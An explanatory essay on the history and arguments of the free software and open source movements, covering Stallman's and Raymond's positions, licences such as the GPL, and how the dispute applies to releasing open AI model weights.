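# Free software, open source and open model weights: should ethical and commercial arguments be kept apart?

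## What free software, open source and open weights give their users

Free software is software that its users may run, study, change and share. Open source is another name for nearly the same software. The programmer Richard Stallman began the free software movement in 1983 and founded its main organisation, the Free Software Foundation (FSF), in 1985. In 1998 part of the community started to promote the same programs as "open source" and put their practical benefits first. The FSF still rejects the new name.

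The refusal is puzzling because the two groups supported nearly all the same programs. Stallman, in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, writes that the two terms cover "almost the same range of programs". One exception is Open Watcom, whose licence counts as open source but does not allow people to make a modified version and use it privately. The groups differed in their reasons for supporting the programs. Stallman holds that users are wronged if they cannot change or share a program, however well it works. Supporters of open source argued that programs get better when many people can change and share them, and by Stallman's account they mostly avoided questions of right and wrong.

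AI developers now release models that anyone can download, and people defend or attack these releases with a similar mix of ethical and commercial arguments. How far the older dispute over free software and open source applies to models depends partly on what a person has after downloading one, which differs from what they have after downloading a program.

### Source code and licences

Source code is the text that programmers write and edit. A line such as `if age < 18: refuse_sale()` makes sense to anyone who knows the language. Many programs are distributed only as executables, long strings of machine instructions that a computer can run but a person can hardly read or alter. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, the FSF's official definition, describes source code as the form of a program that people prefer for making changes, which excludes deliberately scrambled code.

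A licence is the copyright holder's statement of what other people may do with the program. To count as free software, a program must come with four freedoms:

- freedom 0: to run the program as you wish, for any purpose
- freedom 1: to study how it works and change it
- freedom 2: to pass on copies
- freedom 3: to pass on your changed versions

An accountant with a free-software bookkeeping program may use it for any client (freedom 0), pay a programmer to correct the way it rounds tax (freedom 1), give a colleague a copy (freedom 2) and publish the corrected version (freedom 3). Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to the source code. "Free" does not refer to price, since people may sell copies of free software. A licence that forbids commercial use is not a free software licence, because it denies these freedoms to some users.

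Copyleft is a licence rule that anyone who distributes a program, changed or unchanged, must pass on the same freedoms. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL). The author claims copyright, then gives everyone permission to use, change and distribute the program on condition that the terms stay the same. According to the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?*, a programmer's employer may want to sell an improved version as a closed product. When the employer learns that it can legally distribute the improvement only as free software, it usually releases the code rather than throw the work away. The GNU C++ compiler, according to the same page, exists only because of this incentive. The duty normally begins when someone distributes the program, so a company can run its own modified copy on a server and publish nothing. A stricter variant, the GNU Affero General Public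 License, requires a company that offers the public a service built on a modified version to release the source.

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, do not require modified versions to remain free software. A company may take a program under the MIT licence, add features and sell the result without source code. Its customers do not receive, with that version, the freedoms that users of the original have. The GNU Project prefers copyleft but accepts permissively licensed programs as free software.

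The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) lists ten criteria that a licence must meet to count as open source. The program must come with source code, and the licence must allow changed versions and free redistribution. The licence also may not exclude any person, group or field of work, such as business or genetic research. A licence that forbids certain uses, such as surveillance or weapons, therefore fails both this test and freedom 0, even if the restriction has a good purpose.

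### What is in a file of weights

A language model is a very long calculation. Software turns the user's text into numbers, the numbers pass through many layers of simple units, and out comes a probability for each possible next piece of text. In the simplest kind of network, each unit computes something like

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

where the $x$ values come from the layer before, $f$ is a fixed function, and $b$ and the $w$ values are numbers that the model has learned. People usually call all the learned numbers the weights. Training sets them. The developer starts from arbitrary values, lets the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

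*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind from two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The larger version has 70 billion weights, which fill about 132 gigabytes. The first generation of the model learned from 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Nobody wrote the weights by hand, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. The weights also cannot run on their own. In its separate definition of open source AI, the Open Source Initiative treats a model as the combination of the weights, the architecture (the plan of the layers) and the code that runs it.

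A person who has all three can run the model on their own machine. One outside tester compressed the larger Apertus model to 49 gigabytes, small enough for a single high-end graphics card. The user's data never has to leave the building, and the model stays the same until the user changes it. Users of closed models, which are available only through a service run by the developer or a partner, have no such assurance. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to tell whether a number was prime. Scores differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of nominally the same models. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

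Someone who has the weights can also inspect the model as it runs. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor would want to know how confident a model is in its first answer. Most methods for estimating that confidence rely on the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. Someone with the weights can read these probabilities, but a user of a closed chat service sees only the text. Asking the chatbot how sure it is does not help much, because its reply need not match the actual probabilities.

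Users of open weights can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on additional data to adapt it to a task. This takes far less computing than the initial training and does not require the original data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, lists minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes as typical uses. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

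Finally, the holder can share the weights, changed or not, as far as the licence allows. Licences vary a good deal. Meta's Llama models come with restrictive conditions, while Apertus is under Apache 2.0. But a licence only sets out what people may do, and nothing in the file stops someone from ignoring the terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's weights were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence explicitly prohibited this.

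### What usually stays behind

Most developers who publish weights do not release the training data or the training code. Their models are "open-weight" rather than open source in the older sense, and groups still dispute what an AI release must include to be called "free" or "open source". Without the data and the code, outsiders cannot rebuild the model, find out which texts it was trained on, or check whether its training data included the questions in a test, which would make a good score meaningless.

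A few developers publish everything. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions of their models along with the final weights, so that researchers can trace a model's reasoning back to its training documents. They compare their models with Qwen3-32B, for which the Chinese company Alibaba published the finished weights but neither the training data nor the base model, the version before it is trained to follow instructions.

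Complete documentation lets people retrain a model, though few could afford to. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the larger Olmo 3 model at $2.75 million, for about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips. Changing a bookkeeping program, by contrast, usually takes only a programmer and some time. Users without a large budget can use a model's data and code mainly to check and understand it, and would still have to change it by fine-tuning.

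| | What the user receives | What the user can do | What others can do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleft program (GNU C++ compiler) | Source code | Run, study, change, share | Distribute new versions, but only with the same freedoms |
| Permissively licensed program (MIT, Apache 2.0) | Source code | Run, study, change, share | Sell closed versions |
| Fully documented model (Apertus 1.5) | Weights, training data, training code | Run, inspect, fine-tune, share, retrain with enough money | Sell closed versions |
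| Weights-only release (Qwen3-32B) | Weights and the code to run them | Run, inspect, fine-tune, share as the licence allows | Sell closed versions, if the licence allows |
| Closed model (ChatGPT) | Answers from a service | Send requests; with some models, pay for fine-tuning | The developer can change, restrict or withdraw it |

In the last column, a closed model differs from all the others. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that the developer of a closed model can update its safety filters, watch how people use it, cut off a customer or shut the system down. Once a user has downloaded a model, the developer can do none of this to that copy. Whether that is a loss or a gain depends on how one thinks the developer would have used this power.

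### Commercial, user-freedom and safety arguments

People who argue about publishing model weights give three kinds of reasons, often together. Commercial arguments are based on cost, competition, sales or national economic advantage. User-freedom arguments start from the claim that people are entitled to control the software and models they use. Safety arguments are based on preventing serious harm, including harm to people who never use the model.

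The commercial and ethical arguments are easy to confuse because both use the word "control". *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July 2026 on Microsoft's website, has more than 200 signatories, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. They write that open weights "give customers greater control", meaning that a business can keep its data to itself, adapt a model to its needs and avoid dependence on a single supplier. These are real benefits, but a closed supplier could match some of them with a good enough contract, and a customer who cared only about the benefits would then have little reason to insist on the weights. The contract would not be enough for someone who thinks users have a right to control their computing. In slides for FOSDEM, a conference for free software developers, the FSF likewise argues that users should get everything they need to control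 the computing they do with machine learning, including training data that lets them retrain from scratch.

All three kinds of argument can favour publishing the same model. Qwen3-32B will do as an example:

- **Commercial:** Alibaba lets anyone download the weights under Apache 2.0 and, as *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) documents, charges for fine-tuning and dedicated hosting of the same model, so a free download can lead to a paying customer.
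- **User-freedom:** whoever has the weights can run and change the model without Alibaba's permission, and Alibaba cannot take it away.
- **Safety:** outside researchers can look for dangerous behaviour and work on protections, and power over AI is less likely to collect in a few companies, two benefits that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognises in open-weight models generally.

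Safety can also be an argument against releasing model weights, because anyone can switch off the safeguards on a downloaded model, and nobody can recall the copies if it turns out to be dangerous.

The strength of this objection depends on what the model can do. Before releasing Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues removed the refusals from versions of the models and tested whether those versions could be put to dangerous uses. They say the main defence against malicious use is the models' limited ability. Developers of a much stronger model could not rely on that defence and would have to show that its release adds little to what people can already do with existing models and other tools.

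A user-freedom argument does not weaken in the same way as models improve. If anything, it gets stronger, because people depend more on a capable model. This makes "the ethical case" harder to define for AI than it was in the software dispute, where the FSF's ethical argument and the business argument both favoured publishing the code. User freedom and safety are both ethical concerns, and they can require opposite things of the same developer. Even the mild precautions around Apertus conflict to some extent with user freedom. Its developers ask people to accept an acceptable-use policy before they download the weights, while freedom 0, as the GNU Project explains it, means running a program for any purpose without having to communicate with the developer.

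## The case for the name "open source"

On 22 January 1998 Netscape announced that it would publish the source code of its web browser, which was losing users to Microsoft's Internet Explorer. The announcement gave free software programmers an opportunity they had not expected. The browser earned little, but the programmer Eric Raymond (1999) explains in *The Revenge of the Hackers* that Netscape was protecting its more valuable server business. If Microsoft controlled the browser market, it could change the web's technical standards so that only its own servers could handle them.

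Netscape's chief executive told reporters that Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997) had been a "fundamental inspiration". In it, Raymond tried to explain the success of Linux, an operating system that thousands of volunteers were writing together over the internet. A well-known rule in software engineering predicted that such a project would be a mess, because a team of $N$ programmers has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs who may need to coordinate. Ten people make 45 pairs, and a thousand make almost half a million. Raymond credited the success to Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, released new versions early and often, and let users report the faults. His argument concerned quality, speed and cost, and did not depend on users' rights. Open Path's *Something big happened in 1998* instead credits Netscape's decision to an internal memo by Frank Hecker, a Netscape sales engineer.

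Raymond offered Netscape his help without charge. In *Helping Netscape Make History*, he warned that if the company botched the release, American business might not try free software again for more than a decade.

### Peterson's search for a clearer word

Christine Peterson ran the Foresight Institute, a think tank concerned with nanotechnology and AI. In late 1997 the institute held weekly meetings on computer security because its staff thought both technologies would need secure and reliable software. They saw free software as a promising way to get it, but Peterson recalls in *How I coined the term 'open source'* that newcomers took "free" to mean that the software cost nothing. Someone then had to explain that it was "free as in freedom, not free as in beer", and the conversation turned to the price of beer. She writes that nobody at these meetings raised a political objection to the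 name.

In early February Peterson settled on "open source software". A friend in marketing thought the word "open" was overused, and Peterson agreed but had no better idea. On 5 February (Raymond gives the date as the 3rd) she met Raymond and a few others at VA Research, a company that sold computers running Linux, to plan how to promote free software to business. She was not a programmer and doubted that the group would take a proposal from her seriously, so Todd Anderson, a Linux programmer who liked the phrase, slipped it into a remark about something else. A few minutes later another person used it, apparently without noticing. When the group later discussed names, Anderson argued for "open source" and Raymond backed him. The discussion of names takes up about a tenth of Peterson's notes on the meeting.

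The phrase was in use before 1998. On 10 September 1996 the software company Caldera announced an "open-source code model" for DOS, an operating system it had bought from Novell. McWilliams (1996), in *Caldera to release DOS source code*, posted the full press release to an online forum that week. Individuals could use the code at no cost, but anyone who wanted to redistribute it commercially had to buy a licence, so it would not have counted as free software. The blogger drink (2018), in *On the term "Open Source"*, found a forum post from 1993 that also used the phrase. Peterson may well have arrived at it independently, but she was not the first to apply it to software. The 1998 group added a fixed definition and a campaign.

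### Raymond's second complaint

Raymond agreed that "free" was confusing, but he wrote in 1999 that most of the damage came from managers associating free software with communism and hostility to intellectual property. He considered this unfair to the FSF, but thought the unfairness didn't matter because managers decided what to buy based on what they believed.

Any clear word for liberty would have answered Peterson's complaint that "free" can mean "costs nothing", and supporters could have gone on talking about users' rights. Raymond's complaint was that the talk of rights itself put customers off, so he needed a name that left rights out. "Open source" satisfied both of them. In a comment under Peterson's article, Raymond endorsed her account and added that he had already seen that they were planning a marketing campaign, but had said little about it because programmers disliked the word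 "marketing". He was drawn to "open source" partly because it was "ideologically neutral".

### The campaign

According to Raymond, the group discussed most of the tactics at that first meeting:

1. **Start at the top.** For twenty years programmers had tried to persuade their bosses and hoped that the enthusiasm would travel upwards. It rarely did. Netscape moved because its chief executive decided to.
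2. **Lead with Linux**, which had the best-known name, the most software and the most developers.
3. **Aim at the Fortune 500**, the largest American companies. Small businesses spent more in total but were much harder to reach.
4. **Win over the papers that executives read:** the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Economist*, *Forbes* and *Barron's*.
5. **Teach programmers to make the same case**, so that they did not undo the work of a few spokesmen.
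6. **Register "open source" as a certification mark**, a kind of trademark that other companies may put on products that meet a standard.

The sales pitch for open source appealed to the customer's interests and values and left out the advocate's own. Moen recorded this rule in *Eric Raymond's tips for effective open source advocacy*, his notes from one of Raymond's talks. Executives worried about breakdowns, which could cost a big company millions of dollars an hour. They also worried about risk, and Raymond told them that a company that depends on software it isn't allowed to inspect or change has handed control of its business to the supplier. Stallman had been making nearly the same complaint about closed programs since the 1980s, as a matter of users' rights.

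Raymond planned to begin with hardware makers. For a company that sells printers or network cards, the accompanying software is only a cost, so the company loses little by publishing the code, and outsiders may improve it.

The certification mark was a precaution, because Raymond feared that if the campaign succeeded, Microsoft or another large seller would apply the term to something else. Bruce Perens supplied the standard for the mark. He had led Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a Linux system made entirely of free software, and in 1997 its developers had adopted his guidelines on which licences to accept. Perens removed the references to Debian and published the result on 9 February 1998 as the Open Source Definition. He had also sent the guidelines to Stallman, who, Perens recalls, replied that "this is a good definition of Free Software".

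Raymond and Perens founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI) to own and defend the mark, with Raymond as president. The OSI now dates its founding to February 1998, but it did not announce its launch until 22 November, in a statement reproduced in its *OSI Launch* (2007).

The attempt to register "open source" as a trademark failed. Debian's parent organisation disputed OSI's ownership of the mark, as Tech Monitor reported in *Open source initiative gives up on trademark*. OSI then let the application lapse, having concluded that the US trademark office would almost certainly refuse a phrase that merely described the product. This left OSI without a trademark it could use to stop companies from misusing the term. In June 1999 Raymond announced a replacement mark, "OSI Certified", and asked customers not to buy software that claimed to be open source but did not meet the definition (Open Source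 Initiative, *Open Source Certification*, 2007).

### The April summit

Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of computer manuals, had adopted the new name by the end of February. On 7 April he hosted what he had announced as a "Freeware Summit" for Torvalds, Raymond and the developers of some of the programs the internet ran on. He did not invite Stallman, who by then had objected to the new name.

*Free as in Freedom*, Williams's (2002) biography of Stallman, reports several views of the decision not to invite him. O'Reilly and Stallman had quarrelled in public over whether manuals for free programs should be free too. O'Reilly said he had found Stallman inflexible by email and had invited two other people to represent the FSF's side, though he later wished he had invited Stallman as well. Raymond said he had argued for inviting Stallman, and Perens stayed away in protest.

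The participants voted on the names "free software", "open source" and "sourceware". By O'Reilly's count, 9 of the 15 chose "open source", and everyone agreed to use it with the press. Two days later, Raymond wrote in *Open Source Summit* that the choice implied they would try to win over companies for "economic, self-interested, non-ideological reasons".

Nine votes out of fifteen was a weak mandate, especially since the host had left out the name's best-known opponent. But many programmers had already switched to the new name. Raymond claimed that 85 percent of the community's websites changed their wording within six weeks of the campaign's start, which suggests that many people had long been uncomfortable with the FSF's language.

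Michael Tiemann supported the name "open source" with some reservations. His company, Cygnus, sold support for free software, and he had proposed the name "sourceware" himself. He told Williams that open source had been presented as "business friendly and business sensible" and free software as "morally righteous". "For better or worse", people like him thought it more advantageous to side with open source, though he did not say that the moral claim was false.

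### More users with the same freedoms

In June 1999 Stallman complained that open source supporters avoided talking about freedom and principle. Raymond (1999), in *Shut Up And Show Them The Code*, agreed that they did and said it was a tactic. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had no position for or against Stallman's goals. Its members avoided discussing them because, in Raymond's view, such talk persuaded programmers but repelled nearly everyone else. He argued that if it had worked, free software would have reached its 1999 level of success five or ten years earlier. *Frequently Asked Questions about Open Source* (1998), on OSI's website, described open source as "a marketing program for free software" and the economic arguments as strong enough to make a moral crusade unnecessary.

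The argument is good because a licence gives the same permissions to everyone who receives the program, whatever persuaded them to install it. A bank that chooses Linux because it crashes less often may run, study, change and share it just as a member of the FSF may. If the bank pays programmers to improve Linux and they publish their work, the next user gets a better system with the same freedoms and has less reason to buy a closed one. In this way, many companies that care only about reliability could do more for users' freedom than a few people who care deeply about that freedom.

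This argument depends on the definition. According to slides from a talk at FOSS Backstage (2018), a conference on running open source projects, OSI approves only licences that grant the rights needed to exercise Stallman's four freedoms. The argument is stronger for copyleft programs such as Linux than for permissively licensed ones, whose improved versions may reach customers without those freedoms.

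Supporters had a great deal of success to point to. OSI's own timeline, in the Open Source Initiative's *History of the OSI*, includes these events:

- **June 1998:** IBM announced that it would sell and support Apache, a free web server program.
- **July 1998:** Oracle and Informix said they would adapt their databases to run on Linux.
- **August 1998:** *Forbes* put Torvalds on its cover.
- **September 1998:** Intel and Netscape bought a stake in Red Hat, a company that sold Linux.
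- **December 1998:** the research firm IDG reported that Linux's market share had grown by 212 percent in a year.

VA Research, by then called VA Linux, went public in December 1999. Its shares rose 698 percent on the first day, and Raymond's holding was briefly worth about $36 million. The Foresight Institute now says that most of the world's digital infrastructure runs on open source.

It is hard to say how much of this the name achieved. Netscape had made its decision before anyone at VA Research proposed a new name, so the practical argument could evidently persuade a large company while people still called the programs free software. Linux was also improving quickly, and investors in 1999 were paying very high prices for technology companies of all kinds. Raymond's best evidence is that executives who had ignored free software cited the work of open source advocates when they explained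 why they had changed their minds.

Some of the successes also did little directly for users' freedom. Oracle's database and Corel's WordPerfect, both available for Linux, were closed programs, useful to the people who installed them but impossible for them to study or change. Raymond wanted them anyway, because companies would not move to an operating system that lacked the applications they relied on.

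### Perens's resignation

Perens left OSI's board on 17 February 1999, a year after he had announced the new name. In *It's Time to Talk about Free Software Again*, Perens (1999) wrote that open source had played down the freedoms and overshadowed the FSF, and that people had already abused the certification mark. He had seen the campaign as the first of two stages, and now that the world was paying attention, he wanted to begin the second, teaching people about free software.

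Raymond gave a different account in a statement published in Slashdot's *Bruce Perens Resigns From OSI*. He linked the resignation to a quarrel in which Perens had called O'Reilly a parasite on the free software community. Salon's *Name that movement* (1999) reported that Perens declined to give examples of the abuse he alleged. His charge about the mark is therefore hard to assess, but Raymond conceded his complaint about emphasis four months later.

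Perens regretted the split more than the name. In an interview for *Open Source Turns 10* (2008), he still defended open source as a "gentler introduction" for people who would not come to Stallman's arguments on their own. On his website, he calls it unfortunate that OSI disparaged Stallman for a time, and says he always hoped business people would come to appreciate the free software campaign. He says many have, but gives no number.

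Raymond had no second stage in mind. In *Open source its about control and maybe about healing*, he granted that the FSF was right about freedom, "though it's still best we not say that where the suits can hear it".

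## Why the Free Software Foundation refused the name

In 1998 Raymond phoned Stallman, told him about the term "open source" and asked whether he would use it. Stallman said he would have to think about it. By the next day he had decided that Raymond's and O'Reilly's values would dominate whatever people said under the new name, and that keeping the old name was the best way to keep the free software movement's ideas in public view. This account comes from *Open Source*, a chapter of Williams's biography of Stallman, which Stallman revised himself (Williams and Stallman, 2010).

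Stallman gave his reasons later that year in the essay now on the GNU Project's website as *Why "Free Software" is better than "Open Source"*. According to the GNU Project's *Essays and Articles*, an index of its publications, he replaced it in 2007 with *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*. His argument in the newer essay comes down to five claims:

1. A closed program wrongs its users, however well it works.
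2. People learn reasons from the words they hear, and someone who hears only about "open source" learns only practical reasons.
3. People who know only practical reasons will accept a closed program when it works better.
4. "Free" and "open" compete for the same place in people's minds.
5. Anyone who wants users' freedom to last must therefore talk about freedom.

(Stallman himself writes "nonfree" or "proprietary". He avoids "closed" because it is the opposite of "open".)

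The conclusion depends heavily on the first claim. If closed programs wrong nobody, it hardly matters that some users go back to them.

### Whether closed programs wrong their users

In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, Stallman argues that if users can read and change a program, alone or with other people's help, they decide what their computers do. Otherwise the developer decides, and so has power over them. Stallman thinks this power is unjust in itself and also tempts developers to abuse it. By April 2023 the GNU Project's directory of malicious functions in closed programs had about 600 entries. One of his examples is a back door in Amazon's Kindle that can erase books.

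People often ask Richard Stallman about the "advantages" of free software, a word he finds too weak for freedom. He does not think that programmers have a duty to publish, and in his view someone who writes a program and uses it privately wrongs nobody. But he holds that anyone who gives out a copy must grant the recipient all four freedoms.

In 2001 O'Reilly, quoted by OSNews, proposed that developers should be free to offer software on any terms that a user will accept. Bradley Kuhn of the FSF and Stallman replied in *Freedom or Power?* that this was power, not freedom. They define freedom as being able to make decisions that affect mainly yourself, and power as being able to make decisions that affect others more than you. By that test, a company that chooses a closed licence for a program with millions of users is exercising power.

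Raymond (2001), in *Freedom, Power, or Confusion?*, applied Kuhn and Stallman's definition of power to their own position. He argued that they seemed to want a world in which developers could not choose closed licences, which would also mean deciding for other people. He suggested dropping the words "freedom" and "power" and asking whether anyone takes your life, property or time without your consent. In his view, a closed licence doesn't, because you can decline the program, but a law against closed licences would, because the police would have to enforce it. He asked whether Kuhn and Stallman would pass such a law if they could.

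Raymond's test shows at most that closed licences should be legal. Legal conduct can still wrong people, such as breaking a promise to a friend. His point about consent is harder to answer, since a user who understands and accepts the terms seems to have no complaint. Kuhn and Stallman point out that users without the source code can't check for back doors or find out what personal information a program reports, so they may not know what they are accepting. Stallman adds that one person's choice can put pressure on another. For example, anyone who wanted to talk to a Skype user had to install Skype too.

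These replies are good for spyware, or for a program that all your colleagues use, but much weaker for a closed chess program that does exactly what its seller promises and that nobody needs. For the chess program, Stallman has to rely on the claim that no developer should have such power over a user, and people who don't already believe that have little reason to accept it.

Some people who value the freedom to change their software also doubt that most users want it. *The Freedom to Tinker with Freedom?* (Princeton CITP, 2006) is by someone who loved tinkering but expected to buy restricted music anyway. It argues that a legal right to tinker would force on consumers an outcome they would "manifestly not choose for themselves". Mitchell (2020) argues in *Programmer Power* that when free software developers say freedom they mean power, "and specifically their own". The FSF answers that users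 can control a program together. Someone who can't program can still hire a programmer, or install a version that a stranger has repaired. That spreads power over software among many programmers instead of one company, though most users still depend on somebody else's skill.

### What people learn from a name

Stallman grants that a free program under any other name would give you the same freedom today, but he is concerned with what people learn about why that freedom matters. In the GNU Project's older essay, he describes an executive at a Linux trade show in late 1998 who said his company would never make its product open source. The executive said it might instead try "internal" open source, letting its customer support staff see the code so that they could fix faults. People in the audience told Stallman afterwards that the man didn't get the point.

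Stallman thought the executive had understood open source perfectly. If the reason for sharing code is that more people will find more faults, then sharing it with the support staff achieves some of the benefit. The executive had missed a different point, that the customers deserved the code. The advocates of "open source" had chosen the name to avoid raising that point.

Stallman also thinks "open source" is confusing. The novelist Neal Stephenson and the state of Kansas both took it to mean software whose source code anyone can get, a much weaker condition than the official definition. He admits that "free" is confusing too, but he has found no better word. "Libre" works for speakers of French and Spanish, but people in India don't recognise it. He argues, though, that one of the two natural meanings of "free" is the right one, so a person who has grasped "free speech, not free beer" won't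 make the mistake again. Peterson's experience with newcomers gives less reason to expect this.

People can learn ethical reasons from sources other than the name. Raymond insisted in 1999 that OSI had room for people who shared Stallman's beliefs. A note to Stallman's essay mentions a survey of developers on SourceForge, which found that a considerable fraction were motivated by the belief that software should be free, even though the website did not promote the ethical view. Stallman replies that open source supporters who talk about freedom are a minority and not very visible. He still gets messages thanking him for advocating "open source", according to Williams and Stallman, and writes back that he has never supported it.

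### When the closed program works better

Stallman asks how two people would react to a powerful, reliable closed program. A pure open source enthusiast is surprised that the developers managed it without outside help, and asks for a copy. A free software activist turns it down, gets the work done some other way and supports a project to write a free replacement. The enthusiast is being consistent, because someone who uses free software only for its quality has a reason to switch when a closed program is better.

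The choice may come up often. Hill points out in *When Free Software Isn't (Practically) Superior* that most free programs do not have a crowd of volunteers checking the code. The median project on SourceForge had one contributor, and a project larger than 95% of the others had only five. Early versions are often unreliable or lack features. Anyone who believed OSI's promise of better quality would have to explain these failures away or use something else. Hill thinks advocates of user freedom can admit that a program is bad and try to improve it.

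Stallman does not promise that everybody gains from freedom. In Linux Today's *Fight for Software Freedom Far from Over*, an interviewer asked whether hardware makers would benefit from publishing free drivers, the programs that let a computer use their devices. He said he wasn't sure.

The Linux developers faced a choice of this kind in 2002. They needed a program to track the changes that many people were making to the same code. Larry McVoy's company sold a closed one, BitKeeper, and let free software developers use it at no charge. Webster (2005) reports in *KernelTrap* that Torvalds decided in February that it was "the best tool for the job". He told eWeek that it had made him more than twice as productive. Stallman writes in *Thank You, Larry McVoy* that when people objected, the developers said they would switch to a free program when somebody wrote a better one.

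So far this fits Stallman's third claim very well, but BitKeeper's success did not last. Andrew Tridgell, an Australian programmer, worked out how to write a free program that could communicate with it, and in 2005 McVoy stopped offering BitKeeper free of charge. In *Kernel SCM saga*, Torvalds (2005) told the other developers he had hoped this would happen only once there was "a reasonable open-source alternative". According to MIT Technology Review's *Linus's World*, he then wrote a replacement from scratch rather than see them move to a tool he disliked. That replacement, Git, is free software.

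Stallman credits the people who had never accepted BitKeeper and kept pressing for a free alternative. Their pressure does seem to have forced a decision, but Torvalds, who wrote Git, had been happy with the closed program. A practical person can learn from losing a tool that it is risky to depend on one supplier, without ever believing that the supplier did anything wrong, though in this case learning it took three years and a crisis.

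It is also unclear whether practical language makes people indifferent to freedom or whether indifferent people prefer practical language. At a conference in February 1996, two years before the "open source" campaign, Torvalds said he was a fan of PowerPoint, Microsoft's closed program for making slides. Williams reports that Raymond was shocked and put the attitude down to age. Many Linux programmers had grown up with closed software and saw little reason to reject a good program because of its licence. This attitude came before the campaign, so the campaign can't have caused it. Stallman believes that silence about freedom and neglect of it encourage each other.

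### A calculation with invented numbers

The third claim is a prediction about how people behave, and its importance depends on how many behave that way. As a hypothetical example, suppose a campaign based on ethics recruits 100 people, and 80 of them stay when someone offers them a better closed program. Another campaign, based on benefits, recruits 1,000, and 50 stay.

| Campaign | Recruits | Who stays | Number left |
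|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Benefits | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Benefits, with slightly more loyal recruits | 1,000 | 8% | 80 |
| Benefits, with 40 recruits who later learn the ethics | 1,000 | 80% of the 40 and 5% of the other 960 | 80 |

With these numbers the smaller campaign wins, as Stallman would expect. The two are equal when the share of practical recruits who stay is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.80}{1{,}000} = 0.08$$

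At 10% the benefits campaign would lead by 100 people to 80. Stallman could therefore be right that most people recruited on practical grounds leave and still be wrong about which campaign does more for freedom.

The first three rows leave out people who come for the benefits and learn the ethics later, as in Perens's two-stage plan. The last row shows that the campaigns would again be equal if only 40 of the 1,000 came to care about freedom and then stayed at the same rate as the ethical recruits.

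Other omissions don't all favour the same side. People who leave may have written code that everyone else can keep using. Many users can also persuade hardware makers to support a free system, which makes it easier for committed users to stay. But the benefits campaign may reach some of the 100 first and leave them less interested in the ethics.

Many people keep a free operating system but add closed programs to it. Williams and Stallman write that by 2009 nearly all distributions of GNU/Linux (Stallman's name for the combination of Linux and GNU programs) included closed programs. A campaign that judged itself by its number of users would count all these people as successes, while Stallman sees a community that has stopped insisting on freedom.

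### Rivals for mindshare

Stallman calls "free" and "open" "rivals for mindshare" because they are different ideas, but most people have room for only one idea of this kind of software. He argues that once people are used to thinking "open source", they find it harder to notice that the free software movement has a different philosophy, and activists may have to shock them before they see it.

The press changed its language quickly. Williams and Stallman quote a 1998 *New York Times* article describing a movement "known alternatively as free software and open source". A headline about Apple in the same paper the following March mentioned only "open source". Two articles are not much evidence, but they fit what Perens complained of when he left OSI.

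The free software movement can get a smaller share of the public's attention and still reach more people than before. If a campaign makes ten times as many people aware of free programs, and the fraction who hear about users' freedom falls by half, five times as many people hear about that freedom. Williams and Stallman themselves say that the movement was still growing in absolute terms. For his objection to hold, Stallman would have to show that people who learn about "open source" first are harder to win over than people who have heard of neither open source nor free software. That is plausible, but he does not try to measure it.

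He concludes from this claim that free software activists should decline to work on any activity called "open", even a good one, because each contribution "does a little harm on the side" by promoting the open source idea. He says they can find plenty of projects called "free" or "libre" instead. This rule is hard to reconcile with his praise, in the same essay, for the way the two groups work together on software. It also has a drawback he doesn't discuss, since an activist who stays away from an "open" event leaves its audience to people who may never mention freedom.

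### What Stallman conceded, and what he would not trade

Stallman rejected the name more firmly than he opposed the people who used it. In both essays he writes that the enemy is proprietary software, not the open source camp. He accepts that the camp's message has persuaded many businesses and individuals to use and even develop free software. He also allows that a certain amount of keeping quiet about freedom when talking to business "can be useful for the community". Interviewed by Suárez-Potts in *Richard M. Stallman* (2001), he said the free software movement appreciated the efforts to convince companies that they could profit from respecting users' freedom, but had a more important issue to raise.

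The FSF does make some practical arguments. The GNU Project's index includes a 1997 article called "Free Software is More Reliable!" Stallman objects to practical arguments when they replace the ethical one.

Stallman became more worried between the two essays. In the older one, "The GNU Project", he calls recruiting users "just the first step" and asks for "plenty of freedom talk too". In the newer one, he warns that silence about freedom becomes dangerous when the love of freedom starts to look eccentric, and says that this has already happened.

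The older essay also puts more emphasis on credit. Stallman wrote, "We created this community, and we want people to know this." Raymond told Williams that the refusal came from "an odd mix of idealism and territoriality", and this passage partly supports that view. Stallman objected that Raymond was analyzing his psychology instead of answering his views. He had a point, because the five claims could be true even if he also wanted recognition.

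The older essay also makes an argument about bargaining that the newer one mostly leaves out. At a meeting of open source developers in August 1998, several companies said they would publish part of their work and sell closed additions to it, and asked the community to accept this as legitimate. One founder said openly that his company would put as little of its work into the free version as the community would tolerate. If companies decide what to release this way, a community that accepts any offer will get very little.

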